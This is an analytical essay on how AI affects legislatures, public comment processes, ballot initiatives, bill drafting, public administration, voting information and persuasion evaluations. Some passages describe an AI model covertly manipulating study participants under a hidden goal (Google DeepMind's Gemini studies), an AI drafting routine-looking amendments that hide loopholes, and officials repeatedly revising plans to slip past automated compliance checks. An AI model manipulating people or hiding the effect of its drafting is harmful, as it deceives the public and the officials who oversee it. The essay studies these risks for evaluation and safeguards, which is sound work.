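Legislators' offices now receive AI-written letters outside experiments. Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the site InternetUA, quotes a senior caseworker for a British Labour MP who says half of the emails the office receives involve some form of AI and take longer to read and handle. Her figure is an impression rather than a count, and many of those emails probably come from real constituents with real problems.

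Legislators can also use AI to answer constituents. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI increased their trust by making replies more personal. But if chatbots write both the letters and the replies, an office could answer everyone promptly without anyone there learning what constituents think.

### Comments on proposed regulations

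US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment and respond to the significant points. People abused this process well before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its plans for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. An organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, and one student who supported net neutrality used a script to submit another 7 million. The abuse was easy to detect because only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 percent of the total.

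A language model can word every comment differently. In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to charge fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items normally attract a handful. The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, agency insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the vote.

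The evidence for this is weaker than the article's headline suggests. It is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people, so a 4 percent response rate would produce 20,000 messages without any forgery. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a threat of legal action from a federal prosecutor.

The agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written the emails. Five replied, and three knew nothing about them. That is alarming, but with so few replies, the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the five were typical. Two hundred replies would have reduced the margin of error to about 7 percentage points. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers later asked the attorney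 general to investigate.

Federal agencies are in some ways harder to influence with large numbers of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot*, point out that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, only what the comments argue. But a large volume can still take up staff time. If an agency receives 20,000 comments copied from 50 form letters, software can group the copies, and a person can read the 50 letters in two and a half hours at three minutes each. If AI rewrites each copy, reading all 20,000 comments at that pace takes 1,000 hours. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* notes that this could appeal to advocates who simply want to delay a rule.

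So far, agencies have mostly coped. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examines a proposed tax rule on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments, some from people who said they had used AI. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials told GAO that the volume added work but did not substantially delay the rule, and that they had enough staff at the time. They also said they could not identify AI-written comments and had to consider every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it.

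The IRS still has no policy on mass or AI-written comments, although the White House was already working on the problem when *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (Revesz, 2024) described it. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every agency a year to adopt such a policy.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which an official or another credible source blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to government. The cases include public consultations on English local plans, German environmental assessments and Japan's energy strategy. Japanese authorities blocked submissions to the energy consultation from some internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain so far modest compared with some earlier mass comment campaigns. They don't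 claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT existed.

### Ballot initiatives and signature drives

In some countries and US states, citizens can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, argues that AI will make such initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, organising volunteers and tailoring the message to each voter. Altman sees citizens' initiatives as "safety valves" for public discontent, but fears they could cause instability if campaigns can produce them faster than people can debate them.

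Altman illustrates the danger with a hypothetical campaign set in 2029. An AI system detects public anger about immigration, writes a legally sound initiative for mass deportation and runs a signature drive that takes days instead of years. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote and sets off a constitutional crisis.

Drafting is the easy part of getting an initiative onto the ballot. Suppose an initiative needs 500,000 signatures, a lawyer charges $50,000 to write it and each signature costs $8 to collect. The campaign costs $4.05 million, and free drafting would save only about 1 percent of that. AI would have to make signatures much cheaper to change how many initiatives reach the ballot. The petition experiments described earlier suggest that it might where people can sign online. Where volunteers have to collect signatures in person, AI can suggest locations but can't replace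 the volunteers.

Altman's proposed safeguards include watermarks on AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks would help little against a well-drafted ballot initiative, because its danger doesn't depend on who wrote it. A minimum period between qualifying for the ballot and the vote would more directly address Altman's main worry, the loss of deliberation.

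### AI-drafted bills in Congress

Lawmakers and their staff also use AI to write. In the US House of Representatives, bills normally pass through the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn ideas into legal text. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026), based on interviews with eight current and former officials, reports that congressional offices and outside groups are sending the office error-filled AI drafts. One person who has advised the office said that fixing these drafts takes longer than starting from scratch.

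Small errors in a statute can matter a great deal. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* gives the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states and so excludes Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. A former head of the office said that AI also struggles to choose between a tax credit, a deduction and a grant.

Requests rose by 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239, over the first 13 months of the Congress that began in 2025, compared with the same period two years earlier. A widely quoted rise of 72 percent covers only the first 60 days. The workload also depends on how long each request takes. If each one took 30 percent longer to handle, total work would rise by 37 percent (1.057 × 1.3). The 30 percent is hypothetical, as the office has not published such a figure, but its head, Warren Burke, told Congress in March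 2026 that text written outside the office, whether by people or computers, often takes significantly longer to review.

No bill known to have been written entirely by AI has reached a vote in either chamber of Congress. Smaller uses are common. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna faced criticism over an amendment summary that Claude generated, and replied that most staff use it. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a bot that Zach Florman, an aide to Representative Laura Friedman, built to follow events on the House floor. The House has also been introducing Microsoft Copilot, but Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, testified that they felt behind and unsure what the rules allowed.

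The drafting lawyers have been more cautious. They are evaluating Copilot for tasks such as legal research, and they already have a specialised tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law. It returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence, a safeguard that general chatbots often lack.

### Legal zero-days

A more capable system might find flaws in laws already in force. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) borrows a term from computer security, where a zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. A legal zero-day must be a new discovery about how the law works, made by someone outside the legal system. It must take effect without a court case or another official decision, cause significant disruption, and take weeks or months to fix.

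Their main example is Australia's dual citizenship crisis. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but in 2017 several members turned out to hold a second nationality, often without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government risked losing its majority and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The example doesn't fit the definition perfectly, since the High Court had to rule on several of the cases, including the deputy prime minister's.

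To test whether AI can find such flaws, volunteer lawyers planted them in real legislation:

1. The lawyer chose a law in their own field and found the technical provisions it depended on.
2. They looked for a clause where a small change would have large consequences.
3. They rewrote it so that the change looked reasonable but broke the law's purpose.
4. They wrote an explanation of the flaw to serve as the correct answer.

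For example, a food safety act might require every "food business" to recall contaminated products. A lawyer could redefine the term as a business that "prepares food for sale to the public". The definition sounds natural, but a warehouse that only stores food would no longer have to recall anything. Each puzzle took 3 to 10 hours to build. The models saw the original and altered texts, shortened to fit, and had to find and explain the serious flaw. Another AI model graded the answers. In an earlier trial, its grades had matched those of human experts on all 25 answers.

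Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 10 percent correct. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7 percent, and the other four models scored between 1.9 and 5.2 percent. Sadler and Sherburn say the test distinguishes between models, but every model's margin of error includes zero, so the ranking could be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of only nine puzzles. No lawyers took the test for comparison, so it is unknown how far the models fell short of human experts.

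All six models date from the first half of 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the nearest recent evidence, a test of long legal assignments from the legal software company Harvey. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets all the requirements. LLM Reference's *Legal Agent Benchmark* lists six models with scores from 2.1 to 20. These scores are a poor guide to whether models can find legal zero-days, because someone looking for a loophole can keep trying. Models have improved over the past 18 months, so the low scores from 2025 offer little reassurance about current ones.

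### Lobbying through small amendments

The lawyers who built the puzzles did by hand roughly what an AI lobbyist might do. A company rarely needs a new law. It may gain more from changing a few words in a definition, and small changes attract less attention. An AI system could search a long bill for the clauses that affect a client most, estimate what each change would be worth and suggest wording that looks routine. The client would still need a legislator to propose it.

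People already use AI to draft and track legislation. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* cites a congressional staffer who said organisations outside Congress were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislative text. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* reports that lobbyists and state lawmakers use AI transcripts of hearings to follow hundreds of bills in different states. A small charity could benefit from these transcripts as much as an oil company, because neither would need an employee in every state capital.

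There seems to be no documented case of an AI-designed amendment that became law because legislators missed its effect. Such a case would be hard to recognise because the amendment would look like ordinary drafting. The volume of drafting does create an opportunity for this to happen. In the 2023–24 Congress, the House drafting office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. At its more recent staffing of 78 attorneys, that would be more than one text per attorney every working day.

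The Comparative Print Suite would show the changed words in the food safety example, but a reader would still have to work out that the rule no longer covered warehouses. A fair test would give committee lawyers a mix of amendments written by AI and by experienced lobbyists, set a normal deadline, and measure how often the lawyers missed the real effect of each kind.

### Can defenders find the loopholes first?

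Parliaments can use the same models as lobbyists to find loopholes in laws. Sadler and Sherburn told the models they tested to act as reviewers for Australia's parliamentary drafting office, checking a law before it took effect. The full run of o3 cost $24, far less than a lawyer's time would cost.

Defenders have the advantage with new bills, because the drafting office sees the text before it becomes law and can correct a sentence in minutes. They are worse off with old laws, because someone looking for a weakness can search the whole statute book and choose when to reveal what they find, while a government that finds the same flaw needs parliamentary time to fix it. Some flaws can be fixed much faster than others. When New Zealand discovered in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, its parliament turned to urgent legislation. Australia could not fix a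 constitutional problem this way in 2017, because changing its constitution requires a referendum.

False alarms are another obstacle, and the test didn't measure them. If a model flags 40 possible problems in a bill and only one is real, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes on each needs 10 hours to check them all. The House office already has too many AI texts to check, so a reviewing tool with many false alarms could add to its workload.

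### Thresholds and safeguards

The thresholds below are proposals. The last, for lawmakers' own use of AI, is a floor, and the others are ceilings.

| Ability | Proposed threshold | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | Legislators' staff cannot tell AI letters from constituents' own | Probably crossed; GPT-3 came close in 2020 |
| Writing comments | One organiser can submit more distinct comments than an agency can read before its deadline | The writing ability exists; agencies have mostly coped |
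| Running initiatives | A campaign can qualify for the ballot at half the previous cost | Not shown; signatures remain the main expense |
| Designing amendments | Committee lawyers miss the real effect more often than with a skilled lobbyist's draft | Not tested |
| Finding legal zero-days | A model finds a flaw in current law that independent lawyers confirm would disrupt government at once | Not shown; no public test of recent models |
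| Drafting bills | Correcting an AI draft takes expert lawyers less time than writing their own | Not met in the US House, according to people who work with its drafters |

Verified identity would raise the first two thresholds, because an organiser would need a real person for every message. The Los Angeles agency would have learned more from even a confirmation email than it did from its five replies. But identity checks can't show whether people hold the views they send, and could deter those with good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees commenting on their own industry. Schmitz and colleagues favour digital identity over fees, which tend to deter poorer people most.

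Filtering out AI text is a worse option. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a report that some agencies are considering it. A detector that was right 90 percent of the time would reject one human letter in ten, and it would also reject letters from people who used a chatbot to express their own opinions.

Sampling works well for checking whether people sent the comments submitted under their names. An agency could contact 1,000 randomly chosen senders and publish how many confirmed their comments, though people who ignore the message may differ from those who answer. It can't use a sample to decide which arguments to read, because the sample may miss the one comment that identifies a fatal problem in a rule. Some agencies now use AI to sort all the comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) warns that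 this could conflict with their duty to give reasons for their decisions. Legislators who want to know how many people support a bill would do better to poll randomly selected constituents than to count their mail.

For amendments and loopholes, the main safeguard is expert staff with time to read. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) asked for $18.4 million to fund the House drafting office for a year, or roughly $860 for each request it handles. Doubling that budget would be a very small expense for the federal government, but new attorneys would need time to gain experience. The office has 59 percent more attorneys than in the 2019–20 Congress, but their average experience has fallen by 22 percent.

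## How reliable must AI be before it does public administration?

A benefits agency that decides one million claims a year with 99 percent accuracy makes 10,000 mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on who they affect, whether anyone can find them and whether an appeal can correct them. A minimum threshold for government work therefore has to specify more than average accuracy.

### What an average leaves out

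Mistakes tend to fall on people whose circumstances are unusual. Suppose 50,000 of the million claimants have irregular earnings, for example because they work two part-time jobs, and half of the 10,000 mistakes are in their cases. The agency's system is then 99 percent accurate overall, but it is wrong in 10 percent of their cases and about 0.5 percent of everyone else's.

Appeals can matter as much as accuracy. Suppose 6,000 of the mistakes are wrongful refusals. If 30 percent of those people appeal and 80 percent of the appeals succeed, 4,560 people never get the money they are legally owed. A second system makes twice as many mistakes, with 12,000 wrongful refusals, but explains each decision so clearly that 70 percent appeal and 90 percent of them win. It leaves 4,440 people without their money, slightly fewer than the more accurate system. It isn't clearly better, because thousands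 more people have to wait for an appeal, but a floor based on accuracy alone wouldn't account for how many mistakes are corrected on appeal.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) points out that correcting one biased official on appeal does little for the agency's other decisions, while correcting an algorithm improves every later case. But a bad rule in the software also affects everyone it applies to until someone corrects it.

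### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s to 2019, used little more than division. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported no income. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the debt. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

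The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. Officials chose whom to investigate partly by using a risk-scoring model that included nationality as a factor. They often demanded the whole benefit back over a small paperwork mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice for years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

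Better predictions would not have prevented most of this harm. Robodebt did its arithmetic correctly but calculated the wrong thing, and a Dutch family that had made a real paperwork error still didn't deserve ruin. An agency has to establish that a rule is lawful and its penalty proportionate before testing how accurately a system applies it.

### What governments use AI for now

According to Caputo, US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. Some of the most ambitious uses involve writing regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the repeal documents. It also describes a 2025 proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, to use a language model to rescind half of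 all federal regulations.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules, and that the stated standard was "We want good enough" (republished in Undark, 2026). A presenter told staff that the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Ascher (2026) quotes the department's general counsel as saying a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

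"Good enough" is a floor threshold with no number attached, and that number would need to be high. Suppose a rule has 200 provisions and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently. The chance that the whole draft is right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. A wrong provision in a safety rule would apply to every airline or haulage company the rule covers. Lawyers can correct a draft, but the 20 minutes doesn't include their time.

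Outsiders can't easily check how well AI does public administration. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. A more basic obstacle, according to the legal scholar Bridget Dooling's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), is that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rules and readers often can't detect it. Someone who wants to challenge improper use in court therefore doesn't know which rule to challenge.

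In the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the UK government's website, nearly 70 percent of users found the answers useful, but the Government Digital Service concluded in January 2024 that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. People who ask a question usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether a system is reliable enough. Similarly, 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the tool had raised productivity.

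Albania has given an AI system the most senior government title so far. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services portal, as a minister and promised that it would free public tenders from corruption. The people who write the tender requirements and configure the software can still take bribes, even though the software can't. The decree made Rama responsible for the system, so the appointment added no one new to hold accountable. There seems to be no published evaluation of how well Diella judges bids. A fairly simple one could give the system old tenders, including some that courts later found to be rigged, and compare its choices with those of experienced auditors.

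### How accurate is voting information?

Voters now ask chatbots some of the practical questions that election offices answer millions of times. Kevin Greene of Princeton University audited how chatbots and Google's AI summaries answered questions about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Bode and Groome report that most answers were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, but that accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

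By the Pew figures given earlier, about 8.5 million US adults asked chatbots about registration, polling places or postal voting. If each asked one question and the chatbots got 5 to 8 percent of answers wrong, roughly 425,000 to 680,000 people would receive a wrong answer. Far fewer would lose their vote, because many would check elsewhere or notice the mistake.

Other tests produce very different figures, largely because they define a good answer differently. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. Answers had to be complete as well as correct, so an answer failed if it left out a step and the omission could cause a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

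| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

About 88 percent of the English answers therefore contained nothing outdated or wrong, a little below Greene's result. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time in English, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61 percent of the time and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, in June 2026, and chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their figures probably understate accuracy in an average state.

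An agency that required 95 percent accuracy could pass or fail the same chatbot depending on which test it chose. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's in late 2025, and none in a second round in early 2026 that covered fewer states. But a chatbot can make no factual errors and still give incomplete answers. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 89 percent of the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study that found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections.

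Sometimes the safest answer is to refer the voter to an official source. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88 percent of its answers about polling places, which it can't look up without an address, but in only 34 percent of its answers to other questions. Better data can also help without a more capable model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now draws on registration deadlines and voting locations that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. A minimum standard for voting information could require a low error rate in every language the service offers and a link to the office responsible for the answer.

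Election officials have been cautious. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026*, 16 percent of 834 officials said they used AI at work, up from 5 percent in 2024, mostly for social media posts and graphics. Nearly half wanted government guidance on using it, and 63 percent were concerned that AI would make their job harder or more dangerous. Only about one in ten invited officials took part, so worried officials may be over-represented. Three-quarters said their state or local government had provided no extra resources to offset federal security cuts. An office in that position may have nobody free to check an AI-drafted Spanish leaflet, and voters have more reason to believe a mistake in an official leaflet than one from a chatbot.

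### The scrutable state

Caputo argues that AI could make government both faster and easier to check. Modern problems require expert agencies, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for judges, legislators and citizens to follow its work. Courts respond by checking whether the agency followed the right procedure, and agencies respond with more paperwork. The US government recently took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. In a "scrutable" state, outsiders could understand the reasons for a decision and identify who was responsible for it.

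How much AI should do depends on whether people disagree about facts or values. Caputo sees most promise in routine decisions about individuals, such as whether a medical condition meets the legal definition of disability. The rules already exist, and AI can match evidence to them, flag unusual cases and tell a claimant what evidence was missing. Technical rules, such as pollutant limits, involve uncertain science. AI can organise the evidence and show how the conclusion changes under different assumptions, but experts still have to judge the evidence. When the dispute is about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, AI should set out the options and leave the choice to democratic institutions. Otherwise officials could present a political choice as a technical result, which Caputo calls "values laundering".

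To make AI administration checkable, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each important AI system, covering its purpose, test results, known weaknesses, changes and the officials responsible. An update that significantly changed outcomes would require public notice. For example, a new version that raised the refusal rate for disability claims from 30 to 33 percent would turn away 30,000 more people per million without any change to the rules. Courts would presume that an agency's technical work was reasonable if independent auditors had verified it, but a claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw.

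Facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests. Two settings of the same benefits system might each make 10,000 mistakes, one with 2,000 wrongful refusals and 8,000 wrongful payments, the other with the numbers reversed. They are equally accurate, but choosing between them means deciding whether needy people or taxpayers should bear more of the errors. Caputo would make the agency disclose such choices. For large programmes, a legislature should arguably make them.

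Caputo also says the proposal works only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If each new model needs its own equally expensive audit, the dossier just adds paperwork.

### When a later government inherits the rules

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, warns that rules written to make AI checkable can help a future government abuse it. To use AI lawfully, an agency has to turn broad laws into stable tests that an action either passes or fails. A later government inherits those tests and, if it wants to get around the law, can keep revising a plan until it passes.

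Suppose such a government wants tax inspectors to target charities that criticise it. An automated compliance check would block an order that named them, so officials try different selection criteria, such as recent growth, foreign donors or spending on publications. In a simplified form of Peterson's model,

chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴹ,

where *M* is the number of attempts and *q* is the chance that any one of them passes, does the intended damage and survives long enough to matter. If *q* is 5 percent, three attempts have a 14 percent chance of success and thirty have a 79 percent chance. The formula treats the attempts as independent, but officials who learn from each rejection would do better. With human reviewers they would also risk a leak or a refusal.

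Peterson distinguishes auditability from standardisation, which reforms usually combine. In the model, auditability, meaning records that let outsiders see what happened, always reduces the danger. Standardisation, meaning the same predictable test across many agencies, increases it because a trick that works in one office will work in others. When an agency first writes its rules down, the benefit of exposing blatant abuse may outweigh this added danger. Once blatant abuse is rare, further standardisation may mostly help insiders find abuses that still pass the test. Later governments may find the system too expensive to rebuild, even if they want to.

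This model is theoretical and uses no data, and its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. Clearer rules can also close loopholes, and Peterson accepts that if they do so quickly enough, the danger from standardisation can disappear. The argument is also weaker where AI only advises officials or where insiders can't see why a plan failed. Robodebt suggests that a government can overstep even an obvious boundary if nobody enforces it, without having to learn where subtler ones lie.

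The two proposals are partly compatible. Caputo's dossier could include a log of every version that an agency submitted to a compliance check, so that a court would see the 29 rejected attempts behind the one that passed. Peterson's safeguards would add limits on resubmission, reviewers who don't answer to the people seeking approval, and courts that can quickly reverse an abusive decision. Presuming that audited systems are reasonable is riskier, because the presumption would also favor a plan built to satisfy the audit.

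### Does human review work at this scale?

Governments often promise that a person will check what AI decides. According to ProPublica, a Transportation Department official told a panel that many people see humans as a "choke point" and predicted that staff would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case sees 96 cases in an eight-hour day. If the AI is 99 percent accurate, it gets about one of them wrong. After weeks of agreeing with the system almost every time, many people will stop looking closely, a tendency known as automation bias. The table shows the result for a million cases if reviewers catch 30 percent of the AI's errors but wrongly change 1 percent of its correct decisions.

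| AI accuracy | AI errors | Errors caught | New errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 79,000 |
| 97% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 9,700 | 30,700 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 9,900 | 16,900 |

With these illustrative rates, checking every case helps until the AI is about 97 percent accurate, and beyond that it does more harm than good. The break-even point would be different for other reviewers, so an agency has to measure how its own staff perform. Caputo suggests tracking how quickly officials approve recommendations and how often they override them. Override rates become less informative as AI improves. At 99 percent accuracy, a careful reviewer would almost certainly find an error in 500 cases, but at 99.9 percent there is a 61 percent chance that those cases contain no errors. Adding test cases with known errors to the reviewers' work would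 show more clearly how well they catch mistakes.

Review is more effective when it concentrates on doubtful cases. Suppose the 99 percent accurate system can flag the 50,000 cases in which its confidence is lowest, and these contain 6,000 of its 10,000 errors. The same staff could then spend 100 minutes on each flagged case. If they caught 80 percent of the errors in those cases and wrongly changed 1 percent of the correct decisions, about 5,600 errors would remain instead of 16,900. The ability to flag doubtful cases may therefore justify reducing review sooner than a small gain in accuracy would.

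The danger is that agencies will reduce review because they lack staff, rather than because the AI has proved reliable enough to need less of it. Peterson's model includes this limit on reviewer capacity. If reviewers can handle 50,000 cases a year, they can check a quarter of the decisions when AI handles 200,000 but only 5 percent when it handles a million. To keep up, the agency has to treat more cases as clear-cut, whether or not they are.

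An agency could reasonably automate approvals first and keep a person responsible for refusals, since a refused claimant may be unable to pay the rent. It would have to accept some wrongful payments, because trying to recover them years later could recreate the harm of Robodebt. The agency would be justified in reducing human review of refusals once tests showed that this didn't increase errors for any major group of claimants, and that people who appealed could get a prompt decision from someone with time to reconsider the case.

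Random checks would have to continue, because a system can assign high confidence to wrong decisions. Checking a random sample of about 9,500 decisions a year would measure a 1 percent error rate to within 0.2 percentage points. At 100 minutes per decision, this would take about ten full-time reviewers. A separate sample of about 900 claimants with irregular earnings would show whether the system was still wrong in a tenth of their cases, to within 2 percentage points.

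## Can thresholds be measured before harm occurs?

Before a model's release, researchers can test a specific claim about its threat to elections if they name an actor, a task, a setting, a comparator, a measure and a decision rule. No experiment can settle the broader claim that "AI threatens elections", because it doesn't specify who would do what to whom. Even a well-specified test may miss effects that are too small for its sample to detect, that appear only after further training, or that arise only when millions of people use the same system.

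### From a worry to a threshold statement

Suppose an election authority worries that a local campaign could use a chatbot to win a mayoral race. A full threshold statement might read:

> A campaign with $100,000 and no technical staff uses the model to exchange text messages with undecided voters about two fictional candidates for mayor. The model crosses the threshold if, two weeks after one 15-minute conversation, it has raised voters' support for the campaign's candidate at least 3 points more (on a scale from 0 to 100) than experienced canvassers who texted similar voters for the same time. The developer must add safeguards before release unless the whole 95 percent confidence interval for this difference lies below 3 points.

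The extra tools testers should give the model depend on who would use it, since a foreign intelligence service would have more tools than this campaign. Measuring after two weeks excludes effects that fade within days. Comparing the model with canvassers is a demanding test, but for a campaign that already uses AI, it would be better to compare it with the campaign's current model.

The decision rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a small, imprecise test can't establish that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI already applies a similar rule to other risks, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The statement doesn't cover how many voters would answer the texts, so the authority would have to estimate that separately.

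### Why impressions of persuasiveness mislead

A cheaper test is to ask people how persuasive a text seems. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) relied heavily on this when it rated the o1 model "medium" for persuasion, at a time when a "high" rating would have blocked release. Models wrote replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human evaluators then scored these replies, and human replies that had been persuasive on the forum, from 1 to 5. From 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI calculated the chance that a random AI reply would score higher than a random human one. This chance was about 80 to 90 percent for o1 and three other models, below the 95 percent that OpenAI considered clearly superhuman.

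In a second test, people chose the more persuasive of two political messages. A version of o1 without safeguards won 47.1 percent of comparisons with the older GPT-4o, while the version with safeguards refused to write the messages.

Neither test measured whether anyone changed their mind. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* criticises the rating for this reason and warns that such tests could greatly overestimate or underestimate the real effect. In a review of 151 pairs of messages, persuasiveness ratings identified the more effective message only 58 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

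People who rate a message highly also tend to change their views more, which can make ratings seem more useful than they are. The correlation may only reflect that some people are more receptive than others, whereas a developer needs to know which model would change the same people's views more.

Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals were no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. A percentile measures how often one reply beats another, not by how much, so a model could win 95 percent of comparisons by a trivial margin.

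Researchers can measure an AI's persuasive power more reliably by asking people for their own views before and after it tries to persuade them, and comparing the results with a control group. Many studies still use weaker measures. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covered studies that measured attitudes, intentions, compliance or perceived effectiveness, and used the outcome from each that was closest to a real change in belief or behaviour.

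### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

The nine studies Google DeepMind published in March 2026 are the most detailed public attempt to test a model for harmful manipulation. In them, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India). They ran one study in each country on each of three subjects: public policy, personal finance and health.

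Participants first gave their view, on a scale from 0 to 100, on an issue such as a national policy or how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others, split into two groups, had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal. For one group, Gemini was told to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive or invent information.

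Afterwards, the researchers measured efficacy, meaning how much people's beliefs and actions changed compared with those of the card readers. They checked whether people strengthened their original view or switched sides, and whether they would act on their view. In the policy studies, for example, participants could agree to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. The groups and petitions were fictional, which participants learned at the end.

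| Subject | Beliefs, compared with reading cards | Actions, compared with reading cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbot groups changed more | More people agreed to sign a petition; no clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Both chatbot groups changed more | More people invested their bonus; no clear difference in requests for financial advice |
| Health | More people switched sides when Gemini had manipulative instructions; without them, it strengthened views less than the cards did | No clear difference |

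The researchers measured propensity separately, by having another AI model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. Gemini used at least one in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal. Yet participants' beliefs about policy changed by similar amounts in both conditions. Beliefs changed less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

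Success in one subject did not predict success in another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, gives this as a reason to test each high-stakes subject separately. Part of the difference between subjects may arise because the health cards used for comparison were unusually persuasive. Participants thought these cards were reviews from a focus group. Gemini's safety training on health may also have made it dull, and participants found it more repetitive on that subject.

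Results also varied by country, with India differing from the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on health and policy, although their beliefs had strengthened less. A developer that tested only Americans' opinions could therefore misjudge how Indian voters would act.

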